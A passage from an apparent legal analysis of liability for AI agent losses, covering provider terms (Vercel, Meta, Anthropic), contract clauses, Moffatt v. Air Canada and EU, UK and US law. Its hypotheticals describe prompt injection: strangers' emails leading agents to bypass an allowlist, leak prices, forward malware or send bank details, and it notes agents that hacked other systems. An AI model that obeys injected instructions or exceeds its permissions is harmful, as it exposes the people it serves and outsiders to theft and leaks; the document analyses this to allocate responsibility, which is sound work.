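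Harlow's only evidence is the email or complaint that told it about the leak. CoSAI's eight roles don't include outsiders, and its evidence requirements are for the companies that build, supply and use the system. Harlow therefore has to ask the firm for more evidence, and the firm may have to ask its providers for logs they don't have to share. Before the firm connects the agent to its inbox, it should get a written right to those logs and a promise that they will be kept long enough for a supplier to notice a problem.

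## What Vercel's and Meta's terms put on customers

The firm can get a promise about logs only through a contract, and most firms accept whatever contract the provider publishes. Three kinds of clause largely decide whether the firm or the provider pays for a loss. A warranty is a promise that something is true or will work in a certain way, and the customer may be able to claim compensation if the promise is broken. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs, usually when a third party brings a claim. A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other.

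These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. Harlow didn't agree to any terms about the agent, so the clauses don't remove any rights it has against the firm or its providers.

### Vercel's settings argument

Vercel runs a platform where developers build and host websites and applications. In June 2026, it changed its terms because customers were letting AI tools operate their accounts. *Updates to Legal Terms*, a notice from Vercel's vice-president of legal, divides tools into two groups. "AI Functionality" means Vercel's own AI services, including an agent and a gateway to other companies' models. "Third-Party Tools" means any other programs the customer lets into its account, from another company's agent to a simple script with no AI.

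The customer is responsible for what both groups do on its behalf. It must review and authorise the actions of Vercel's AI and pay any charges an outside tool incurs, even without the customer's knowledge. Vercel provides activity logs so customers can see what happened.

In the notice, Vercel explains why customers should pay when its own AI makes an expensive mistake. Its reason is that the customer's settings and permissions determine what the AI may do. That is a good reason in simple cases. For example, a customer who lets an agent delete its live website could have prevented a mistaken deletion by withholding that permission.

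The reason is weaker when an outsider's message makes the agent misuse a permission it needs. Suppose the invoice firm hosts its client on Vercel and has another company's coding agent fix the client when suppliers email about problems. The agent needs permission to publish new versions, and a stranger's email leads it to publish one without the allowlist check. The firm granted the permission properly. The agent stayed within it, because permission to publish covers a change a stranger asked for as well as a repair the firm wanted.

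Even so, the firm should probably bear this loss rather than Vercel. The firm could have required a person to approve each new version, or kept the agent that reads strangers' emails away from the publishing tool. Vercel received a valid request from a tool the firm had connected, and had no obvious way to know that a stranger was behind it.

The answer changes if the coding agent is Vercel's own, because Vercel then decides how the agent handles outside text, what it checks before publishing and which settings the customer gets. If Vercel offered no setting that required approval for a new version, the firm could only accept the risk or stop using the agent. The settings argument justifies holding a customer responsible for a choice only if the customer had that choice. Under CoSAI's framework, Vercel would be partly accountable as the application's developer.

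The notice is also vague about disputes. Vercel doesn't say who decides whether an action was within scope, only that customers are responsible for reviewing their settings. It adds that its "contractual protections continue to apply inline with your instructions". This seems to allow a claim if Vercel's AI ignores a setting, but the notice only summarises the contract, so a customer would have to find that protection in the full terms.

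### Meta's paused terms and the ones still in force

Meta's Commercial Terms cover any business use of its products, including Facebook pages, advertising and WhatsApp business accounts. In October 2026, Meta previewed a new version, due to take effect on 30 October, that included a section on AI features. Under that section, customers would be "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with such AI features" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026).

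That version never took effect. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (2026) reports that Meta first moved the date to 20 November, and that a court in Oslo then temporarily banned it from enforcing the terms. The UK's competition regulator opened an investigation, and Meta paused the changes on 5 November. The dispute was mainly about a different clause, which would have let Meta's software collect material from businesses' websites. Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) attributes the pause to concerns about the company's web crawlers and says Meta expects to discuss revised terms in early 2027. It doesn't mention the AI section, which could therefore return with little change.

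Meta's existing terms for AI-generated advertisements make advertisers responsible for checking AI content that they use or post, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). The paused wording would have gone further, making them responsible for everything the features produced or changed, even when Meta had switched the features on automatically. Meta told the trade publication Adweek that advertisers can opt out of individual features. But advertisers can't check changes they don't know about, and they may not know that they need to opt out.

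Search Engine Journal's *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* reports that businesses would have accepted these terms by continuing to use Meta's products. According to the National Law Review, Meta's notice told those that disagreed to "stop all access or use of our products for business or commercial purposes". A shop that takes most of its orders through WhatsApp can't realistically leave over a liability clause it dislikes, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it considered the risk or thought the terms fair.

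Meta's existing Commercial Terms, dated March 2024, remain in force and contain an indemnity. *User indemnification of Meta for third party claims* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause. If anyone brings a claim against Meta related to a business's "services, actions, content or information" on Meta's products, the business must cover Meta. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI. Meta could argue that a reply from a business's agent is part of the business's services, while the business could point out that Meta's software wrote it. ConductAtlas counts similar clauses on 225 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

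Meta has separate Business AI Terms, which aren't among the four documents it paused. The National Law Review says the Business AI Terms require a business to indemnify Meta for claims, losses and legal fees arising from its use of Meta's Business Agents or from what those agents write. They also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits, lost revenue and indirect losses, as far as the law allows. This is a legal commentator's summary, and the contract itself may contain exceptions, the most important of which would be for faults in Meta's own service.

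In TechCentral's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic in enterprise AI*, Meta's head of product, Naomi Gleit, says the company wants these agents to complete payments, process bookings and place orders. The article also reports that hackers had just persuaded Meta's own AI support chatbot to give them access to prominent Instagram accounts. Gleit blamed a flawed "technical check" in the underlying support function. If a similar check failed in an agent Meta supplied to a shop, the shop couldn't see or fix the fault. Unless the terms included an exception, the shop might still have to pay Meta's legal costs if an affected customer sued.

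Meta accepts more liability for Muse, its consumer agent, in Britain than in the United States, according to El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic-language report on a comparison by Politico. The US terms cap Meta's liability at $250 except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, and exclude losses from the agent's unintended or unauthorised actions as far as the law allows. The British terms have no cap, and liability depends on whether Meta used reasonable skill and care. Meta changed the British terms after weeks of talks with the UK's competition regulator, which also enforces consumer law. Businesses can't count on the same protection, because consumer law gives individuals rights that companies usually lack. But the comparison suggests that the $250 cap was a commercial choice, not a technical necessity.

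### What model developers promise a business

The invoice firm also has a contract with the company that supplies its model. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business that uses a beta service gets it "as-is", with no right to an indemnity. Anthropic limits its liability for that service to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is less. These terms apply only to beta services, so the firm should check whether any part of its agent depends on one. Companies often release new agent features in beta, as Salesforce did with Agentforce Coworker.

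Loyal Agents, a project to get AI companies to accept duties such as loyalty and care towards users, surveyed the terms of four model developers in April 2026. It found that under OpenAI's business agreement, the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". "Agents" here has the older legal meaning of people authorised to act for someone else. The clause makes it harder for a customer to argue that OpenAI took on the duties a human representative would owe. xAI's business terms have a similar clause. The consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have no such clause, but they place most of the risk of relying on the output on the user.

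Google's terms also include an indemnity clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, that requires business users to defend Google against claims related to their content or their use of its services. So a firm could owe one indemnity to the company that hosts its agent and another to the company that supplies the model, while neither company promises to pay if the agent follows an outsider's instructions.

| Terms | What the customer takes on | Status | Basis |
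|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's June 2026 terms | Actions by Vercel's AI and by tools the customer connects | In force | Vercel's own summary |
| Meta's Commercial Terms of March 2024 | Claims against Meta related to the customer's services, actions or content | In force | A clause quoted by a monitoring site |
| Meta's revised Commercial Terms | All risks of AI features and what they produce | Paused | A clause quoted in legal commentary |
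| Meta's Business AI Terms | Claims from using Business Agents; lost profits and indirect losses | Not among the paused documents | Legal commentary only |
| Anthropic's terms for beta services | Nearly all losses above a cap of $1,000 or less | In force | Anthropic's own text |

The firm isn't limited to the model developer's terms if it buys a finished agent from another company. Loyal Agents points out that the agent's provider can accept duties in its own contract that the model developer has refused. The provider would then be promising something its own supplier hasn't promised it, so it will want to keep the promise narrow.

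### What a larger customer can negotiate

Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) warns sellers of agents against disclaiming everything. Such disclaimers are common in product trials, but experienced buyers take them as a sign that the seller doesn't trust its agent. The law firm recommends a warranty that the agent will work largely as described within a defined scope, with exclusions for misuse, the customer's own configuration and failures in other companies' systems.

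The scope goes in a schedule, a list attached to the contract. It sets out what the agent may do, which systems it may use, what sets it off and when a person must approve an action. Mayer Brown recommends this to protect sellers, who might otherwise have to answer for anything an agent could foreseeably do. It helps customers too, because they can point to a specific line that the agent crossed. A schedule for the invoice agent might look like this:

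| Action | Condition | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Only orders from the supplier whose email the agent is handling | The client's developer |
| Send a query | Only to an exact address on the firm's list | The mailbox provider |
| Confirm an amount | A clerk has seen the whole message and the original order | The client's developer |
| Agree a new price or change payment details | Never | The client's developer, by supplying no tool for it |

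The mailbox provider can refuse messages and the client's developer can limit what the client reads, but neither can promise what the other will do. The firm would therefore need to put each limit in its contract with the company that enforces it.

A promise about code protects the firm better than a promise about the model's behaviour. According to a Mondaq article on UK contracts, suppliers usually promise only to use reasonable skill and care or follow good industry practice. A supplier can keep that promise even if its agent does something disastrous. If the supplier breaks it, perhaps by skipping its tests, the customer still has to prove that this caused the loss, which is hard because an AI system may not behave the same way twice. A promise that the service refuses any address not on the list avoids much of this difficulty, because if an email went to another address, the provider's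 own delivery record should show that the service didn't refuse it.

Approval points need more care because they can work against the customer. Mayer Brown suggests that sellers require human review of important decisions, partly to limit their own exposure. If the contract makes a clerk approve all 200 replies a day, the seller can blame the clerk for any bad reply, though Anthropic's tests suggest the clerk will miss most bad replies. Mondaq's article advises customers not to accept sole responsibility for oversight where it isn't technically possible. The firm could agree to review only confirmations, if the software displays everything the clerk needs.

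The firm could also ask for specific security duties, such as testing the allowlist on every sending route after each update and repairing a broken check within a set number of days. It should also ask for prompt notice of incidents. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak for about five months before it told customers, and had good reason not to publish the details. A notice clause can let the provider withhold how a flaw works but require it to tell customers which feature to switch off. If a customer's data has leaked, the provider should have to tell the customer within a day or two.

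If the liability cap is too low, a breach of any of these duties will bring little compensation. Mondaq's article says that caps in IT contracts are often 100% of a year's fees or similar, which bears no relation to what an agent can leak. A separate, higher cap for data leaks deals with this without raising the provider's liability for ordinary problems such as slow service. Suppliers' indemnities usually cover intellectual property disputes but not stolen data, so the firm can't recover what it pays Harlow unless the clause also covers outsiders' claims over stolen data.

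The firm may not have the bargaining power to get any of this, since Mayer Brown is describing negotiations with large buyers. A small firm that signs up online probably can't change a provider's standard terms, but it can still compare them with other providers' terms or run a trial before it commits.

### Who can price the risk

Providers can reasonably argue for broad disclaimers because they don't know what a customer's agent can read, how carefully the customer wrote its instructions or what a leak would cost. Two customers might pay the same fee for the same mailbox, one with three exact addresses on its allowlist and the other with no allowlist. If the provider had to pay for every loss, it would have to charge careful customers for the carelessness of others, and customers would have less reason to be careful. Vercel says it is "unable to determine" afterwards which actions a customer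 knew about.

Some providers can see more than others, though. Meta (2025) tells people who chat with a business through its AI that Meta can see the conversation. Meta also hosts the agent, so it could study failures across many businesses, which no single business could do. What Anthropic can see depends on how a customer buys its models. For customers who use them through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's terms say it generally can't see what goes in or comes out. The exception is "Covered Models", for which it may keep and review this data for safety.

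Customers argue that they can't inspect or repair the service. The National Law Review makes this point about Meta's AI clause, which would have put the risk on the party that knew least about how the model behaves. A disclaimer that covers the provider's own bugs also gives the provider less reason to find them, much as Zhang and Xu's model predicts for companies that don't pay for the harm they could prevent.

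Both arguments are right about different losses. A provider can't estimate how broad each customer's allowlist will be, but it can test whether its own code enforces the list. So it is fair for the provider to exclude losses caused by what the customer put on the list and to pay, up to some limit, when its check fails. It is harder to decide who should bear losses from prompt injection, because nobody can make a model immune to it. The customer can at least limit what a misled agent may do, so it will probably bear most of this risk unless the provider advertised more resistance than the model has.

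### One leak under two contracts

Suppose the firm pays its mailbox provider £12,000 a year to run the agent's mailbox and enforce its allowlist. An email leads the agent to send Harlow's prices to a stranger whose address isn't on the list, and a bug in the provider's code lets the message out. All the figures here are invented.

The firm spends £15,000 finding out what happened and £5,000 on lawyers, and pays Harlow £40,000 to settle its claim. Harlow also stops deliveries for a month, which costs the firm £30,000 in lost profit. The total is £90,000.

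Under a broad disclaimer, the provider supplies the service "as is" and the firm is solely responsible for everything its agent does. The contract excludes lost profits and caps all other claims at a year's fees. If the disclaimer holds, the firm recovers nothing. The firm could argue that the provider sold it an allowlist, and that a disclaimer covering a failure to apply the list would make the sale meaningless. According to Mondaq's article, UK courts are reluctant to read a contract so that a party's core obligation becomes a "mere declaration of intent". Even if the firm won that argument, the cap would limit its recovery to £12,000, less than it spent on the investigation.

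An indemnity could increase the firm's loss. If Harlow had also sued the provider, and the provider had spent £20,000 defending itself, the firm might have to pay that cost under a clause like the one the National Law Review describes in Meta's Business AI Terms. The firm's total loss would then be £110,000.

Suppose the firm had negotiated a warranty that the provider will refuse every address not on the list. If the provider breaks it, the provider pays for investigation, legal costs and outsiders' claims up to a separate cap of £100,000. Lost profits are still excluded, as are losses caused by the firm's own entries. The firm recovers £60,000 and bears £30,000.

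| Contract | Cause of the leak | Firm recovers | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad disclaimer, which holds | The provider's bug | £0 | £90,000 |
| Broad disclaimer, but the firm proves a breach | The provider's bug | £12,000 | £78,000 |
| Negotiated clause | The provider's bug | £60,000 | £30,000 |
| Negotiated clause | The firm had approved all of postbox.example, and the stranger had an account there | £0 | £90,000 |

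In the last row, the provider did what it promised. The result would have been the same if the prices had gone to Northgate's hijacked mailbox, because that address was on the list. To recover anything in that case, the firm would need a warranty from the client's developer that the agent can't read Harlow's orders while answering Northgate.

The provider would probably charge more for the negotiated clause. Its main worry would be a bug that affects many customers at once. If it has 500 customers each paying £12,000 a year, one faulty update that costs 100 of them £60,000 each would use up its entire annual revenue of £6 million. The provider might therefore insist on a limit for all its customers' claims together, and the firm should ask about one before relying on its £100,000 cap. If that limit were £2 million and the 100 customers shared it equally, each would get £20,000.

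## What the law lets an injured outsider claim, and from whom

Harlow isn't a party to any of these contracts, so if its prices leak, it has to bring a claim under the general law. The available claims vary by country, and a private person often has rights that a company like Harlow lacks.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied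 within a week, but never got the discount. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, such as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), often present the separate-entity theory as the airline's own argument rather than the tribunal's interpretation.

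The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. For this claim, a person must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. It made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page, and customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal made two $10 mistakes in its sums. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

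The Moffatt decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from older rulings about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline.

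The case also involved no attacker. If a stranger's email makes the invoice agent send Harlow's prices to a rival, Harlow hasn't relied on any statement, so negligent misrepresentation doesn't fit. The ruling is more useful to someone who receives a phishing email from a company's real support address, as in the Intigriti research, because that person relied on a message from the company. The company would argue that a criminal was behind the message and that it had taken reasonable care. The tribunal found Air Canada careless without any evidence of how the chatbot worked, but a company that verified senders and limited what its agent could do would have a much better defence.

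### The CMA's comparison with an employee

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, similarly tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does" (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 9 March 2026). This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent, so a shop can't tell an unhappy customer to complain to the model provider instead.

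The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may also have to compensate the people affected. The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it indicates what the CMA will expect when it uses those powers. The guidance covers dealings with consumers, so it doesn't help Harlow.

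The CMA's examples involve wrong prices, refused refunds and unlabelled endorsements. None involves an outsider hijacking the agent, but the comparison with an employee still helps. If a criminal tricked a clerk into emailing a customer's bank details to a stranger, the firm couldn't avoid all responsibility by saying the clerk had been fooled. A court would ask whether the clerk had been careless, but it can't ask that about a model, so it would more likely ask whether the firm had been careless in giving the agent access to bank details and letting it write to strangers.

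The CMA also tells businesses to have a person "actively checking" the agent's decisions. A firm would have trouble showing that it did this if its clerk clicked "approve" 200 times a day.

### What California's rule leaves open

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording is broad enough to cover the invoice firm, its client's developer and the model provider. The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

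The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The claimant still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or was less to blame than somebody else. In a prompt-injection case, the obvious defence is that a criminal caused the harm, which the ban still allows. The ban would help a claimant more if an agent went wrong without any attack.

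Defendants may find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen an attack. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) points out that leaders of AI companies have said that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that could harm third parties. Model providers also publish attack success rates above zero. A business that connects such a model to a public inbox has been warned that attacks can succeed, so the dispute is more likely to be about whether its precautions were good enough.

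### When software counts as a defective product in the EU

The rules so far mostly help an outsider sue the business that used the agent, but the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, can make the software's manufacturer liable. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

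The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Its main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer counts as a manufacturer. A company that makes a component, such as a model inside someone else's agent, can also be liable if a defect in that component made the whole product defective.

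A business that only uses an agent isn't normally a manufacturer. But the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so the invoice firm could be liable as a manufacturer if it wrote its own client. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can also count as its manufacturer. Giving an agent a tool its developer never planned for, such as one that runs commands, might be a substantial modification, but choosing suppliers for an allowlist surely isn't.

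A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, the other products likely to be connected to the product, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale can't escape liability by saying the product was safe at launch if the defect came from a later update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

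It is less clear whether a model is defective just because it sometimes follows a stranger's instructions. A model provider would argue that nobody is entitled to expect immunity to such instructions, since the National Cyber Security Centre and the providers themselves warn that models don't have it. This argument is decent for the model but weaker for the finished agent, because the agent's developer knows that the model can be fooled, and people might reasonably expect something outside the model to limit what the agent can do. The Directive also lets manufacturers escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made a defect impossible to discover, unless a country removes that defence. The defence would probably fail for prompt injection in general, which researchers have discussed publicly for years.

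If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer is still liable to the injured person for all of it. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a criminal exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the criminal or from another company that was at fault. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

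Contract terms can't exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, so an "as-is" clause or a $1,000 cap doesn't affect that person's claim. An indemnity could still require the business customer to reimburse the provider afterwards.

The Directive also helps outsiders who have no logs. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules could greatly help someone trying to work out which of several companies' software failed.

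### Whose losses the Directive covers

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Damage | Does it support a claim? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property a person uses at least partly for private purposes | Yes, except to the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
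| Loss or corruption of private files | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Loss or corruption of files used for work, even partly | No |
| A leak of personal data | Not by itself |
| A purely financial loss, such as money paid to a criminal | Not by itself |

Most of the harms a mailbox agent is likely to cause are in the last two rows. Such an agent sends messages, so it can easily reveal secrets or help someone steal money, but it will rarely injure anyone. The Directive makes it easier to sue a software company, but it doesn't cover the losses that EchoLeak or ForcedLeak would probably have caused.

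People whose personal data leaks can also claim compensation for financial loss and distress under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They usually claim against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in the example is the firm. A processor, such as a mailbox provider handling data on the firm's behalf, is liable only if it broke the rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller escapes liability for a leak caused by a third party only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

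The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. An older agent may remain under the 1985 rules unless a later change is big enough to make it a new product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law to match it as far as possible. The injured person might also have a claim against the state for the delay. The UK, which has left the EU, still relies on a 1987 law that doesn't clearly treat standalone software as a product.

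### What the EU AI Act requires from providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) regulates how companies build and use AI, but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The invoice firm is a deployer if it buys a finished agent. If it builds one for its own use, it can be both. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems:

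| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions for use |
| Build in logging and ways for people to oversee it | Assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Make it resistant to attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour | Make sure the input data is suitable, as far as the deployer controls it |
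| Explain its capabilities and foreseeable risks to deployers | Monitor it, report serious problems and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

This division resembles the better parts of CoSAI's framework. The deployer has a duty over input data only "to the extent" that it controls the data, a sensible limit for a system that reads strangers' emails. A deployer can become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

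Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

Most mailbox agents fall outside these rules because confirming invoices, answering sales enquiries, arranging meetings and handling ordinary complaints aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does normally include agents that rank candidates from job applications in an inbox, and agents that assess whether a person should get credit or public benefits. The invoice firm could therefore take on new duties by asking the same agent to decide which sole traders can pay later.

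The AI Act imposes some duties even when an agent falls outside its high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people to let them know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. Companies that supply general-purpose models must tell businesses building on them what the models can and can't do. An injured outsider can report a suspected breach to a national regulator, but must claim money under another law. The AI Act can help with that claim, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the outsider suffered.

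### Negligence and product claims in the United States

The US has no general federal law on liability for AI agents, so an injured outsider has to rely on older rules. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that courts often follow, a computer program is legally an instrument of whoever uses it, not an agent. Dickinson Wright concludes that a company can't claim its AI acted on its own, and says courts have been consistent that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". That conclusion seems too confident for cases of prompt injection, especially as one of its main examples is *Moffatt*, which was decided by a Canadian tribunal rather than a court.

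According to Keith (2026) in *Panel*, an injured person who claims negligence generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Harlow may have difficulty showing a legally recognised injury, because many US states limit negligence claims when the only loss is financial, and a lost contract is a financial loss.

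A product claim requires the AI system to count as a product and to have a defect or inadequate warnings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, but it did not decide whether the company was liable. The case also concerned a chatbot's conversations with its own user. A bug in an allowlist looks more like an ordinary software defect than a harmful conversation does, but Harlow would still have to overcome the limits on claims for financial losses.

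The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue if they lose at least $5,000. Generally, someone must have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. An attacker who hijacks an agent may well meet this test, but the firm that owns the agent probably doesn't. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may give no clear answer even when an agent hacks somebody else.

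### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close that gap. Targeted News Service carries the release in which they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main parts:

- Parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.
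- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The first part needs careful wording because an agent can't be reckless in the usual legal sense. Hawley put it more clearly in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the court would examine the operator's decisions.

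The bill probably wouldn't help Harlow recover its losses from the price leak. The invoice agent had permission to read the order records and send email, so it misused its access without breaking into anything. The bill would be more relevant if a stranger's email led an agent that can run commands to attack Harlow's server. The firm's liability would then depend partly on whether it was reckless to let an agent that reads strangers' mail run commands.

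The bill has not become law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes". If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which may improve the bill's chances. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

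Two other proposals address an outsider's position more directly. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The CMA takes nearly the opposite approach and holds the business that uses the agent responsible to consumers, regardless of who built it.

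### Anna's photographs and Harlow's prices

Suppose the invoice firm is in an EU country that has enacted the Product Liability Directive, and that the new rules cover its agent. The firm also sells machines to households and lets the agent answer their emails. A criminal's email makes the agent forward an attachment to Anna, a private customer. The message comes from the firm's real address, so she opens the attachment, and it erases the family photographs on her home computer. Recovering them costs €900. The agent also sends the criminal her bank details, and he uses them to steal €3,000.

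Anna can claim the €900 from the client's developer if she can show that the client was defective. She might argue that software built to read strangers' emails shouldn't forward their attachments to other people without a check. If the developer supplied a working check and the firm turned it off against clear warnings, the developer could argue that its product was safe. The developer can't defend itself just by saying that the firm or the criminal was also at fault. If the firm wrote its own client, Anna can make the same claim against the firm.

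The €3,000 is a purely financial loss from a data leak, so the Directive probably doesn't cover it. Anna's better claim is against the firm under the GDPR. The firm would have to prove that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult if the agent didn't need her bank details to answer her email.

Suppose the agent sends Harlow's prices to a rival, and Harlow loses a contract worth €50,000 in profit. Harlow is a company, so it can't claim under the Directive, and a price list for parts isn't normally personal data. Its best claim is probably for breach of contract, if its supply agreement with the firm requires both sides to keep prices confidential. The agreement doesn't need to mention AI, because the firm's duty to protect the prices applies however it handles its mail. Without such a clause, Harlow would have to rely on national law about trade secrets or carelessness, and many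 legal systems restrict claims for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

| Loss | Strongest claim | Against whom | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's photographs | Defective product | The client's developer, or the firm if it wrote the client | Showing that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Anna's stolen €3,000 | Breach of data protection law | The firm | Linking the theft to the leak |
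| Harlow's lost contract | Breach of confidentiality | The firm | Having a contract that covers the prices |

Harlow could try to sue the mailbox provider if a bug in the provider's allowlist let the email through. But Harlow has no contract with the provider and no product claim, so it would probably do better to sue the firm and leave the firm to recover what it can from the provider. The owner of Penrose, the one-person workshop, could use the GDPR as an individual if the agent leaked their home address, but couldn't claim under the Directive for business files the agent destroyed.

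### No ruling yet on a prompt-injection loss

No court appears to have decided who must pay for a loss caused by prompt injection. One reason may be that the best-documented flaws, such as EchoLeak, had no known victims, and a person whose data leaked in such an attack might never learn the cause. Companies may also settle privately, as the firm and Harlow did in the earlier example.

Dickinson Wright describes two pending lawsuits against OpenAI after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws, arguing that OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to restrict how OpenAI develops and advertises its products. OpenAI disputes the nonprofit's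 claims and points to its precautions, including holding back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

These cases may establish how careful a developer has to be with an agent that can hack. They are less likely to settle how a provider and a customer should share a loss, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.
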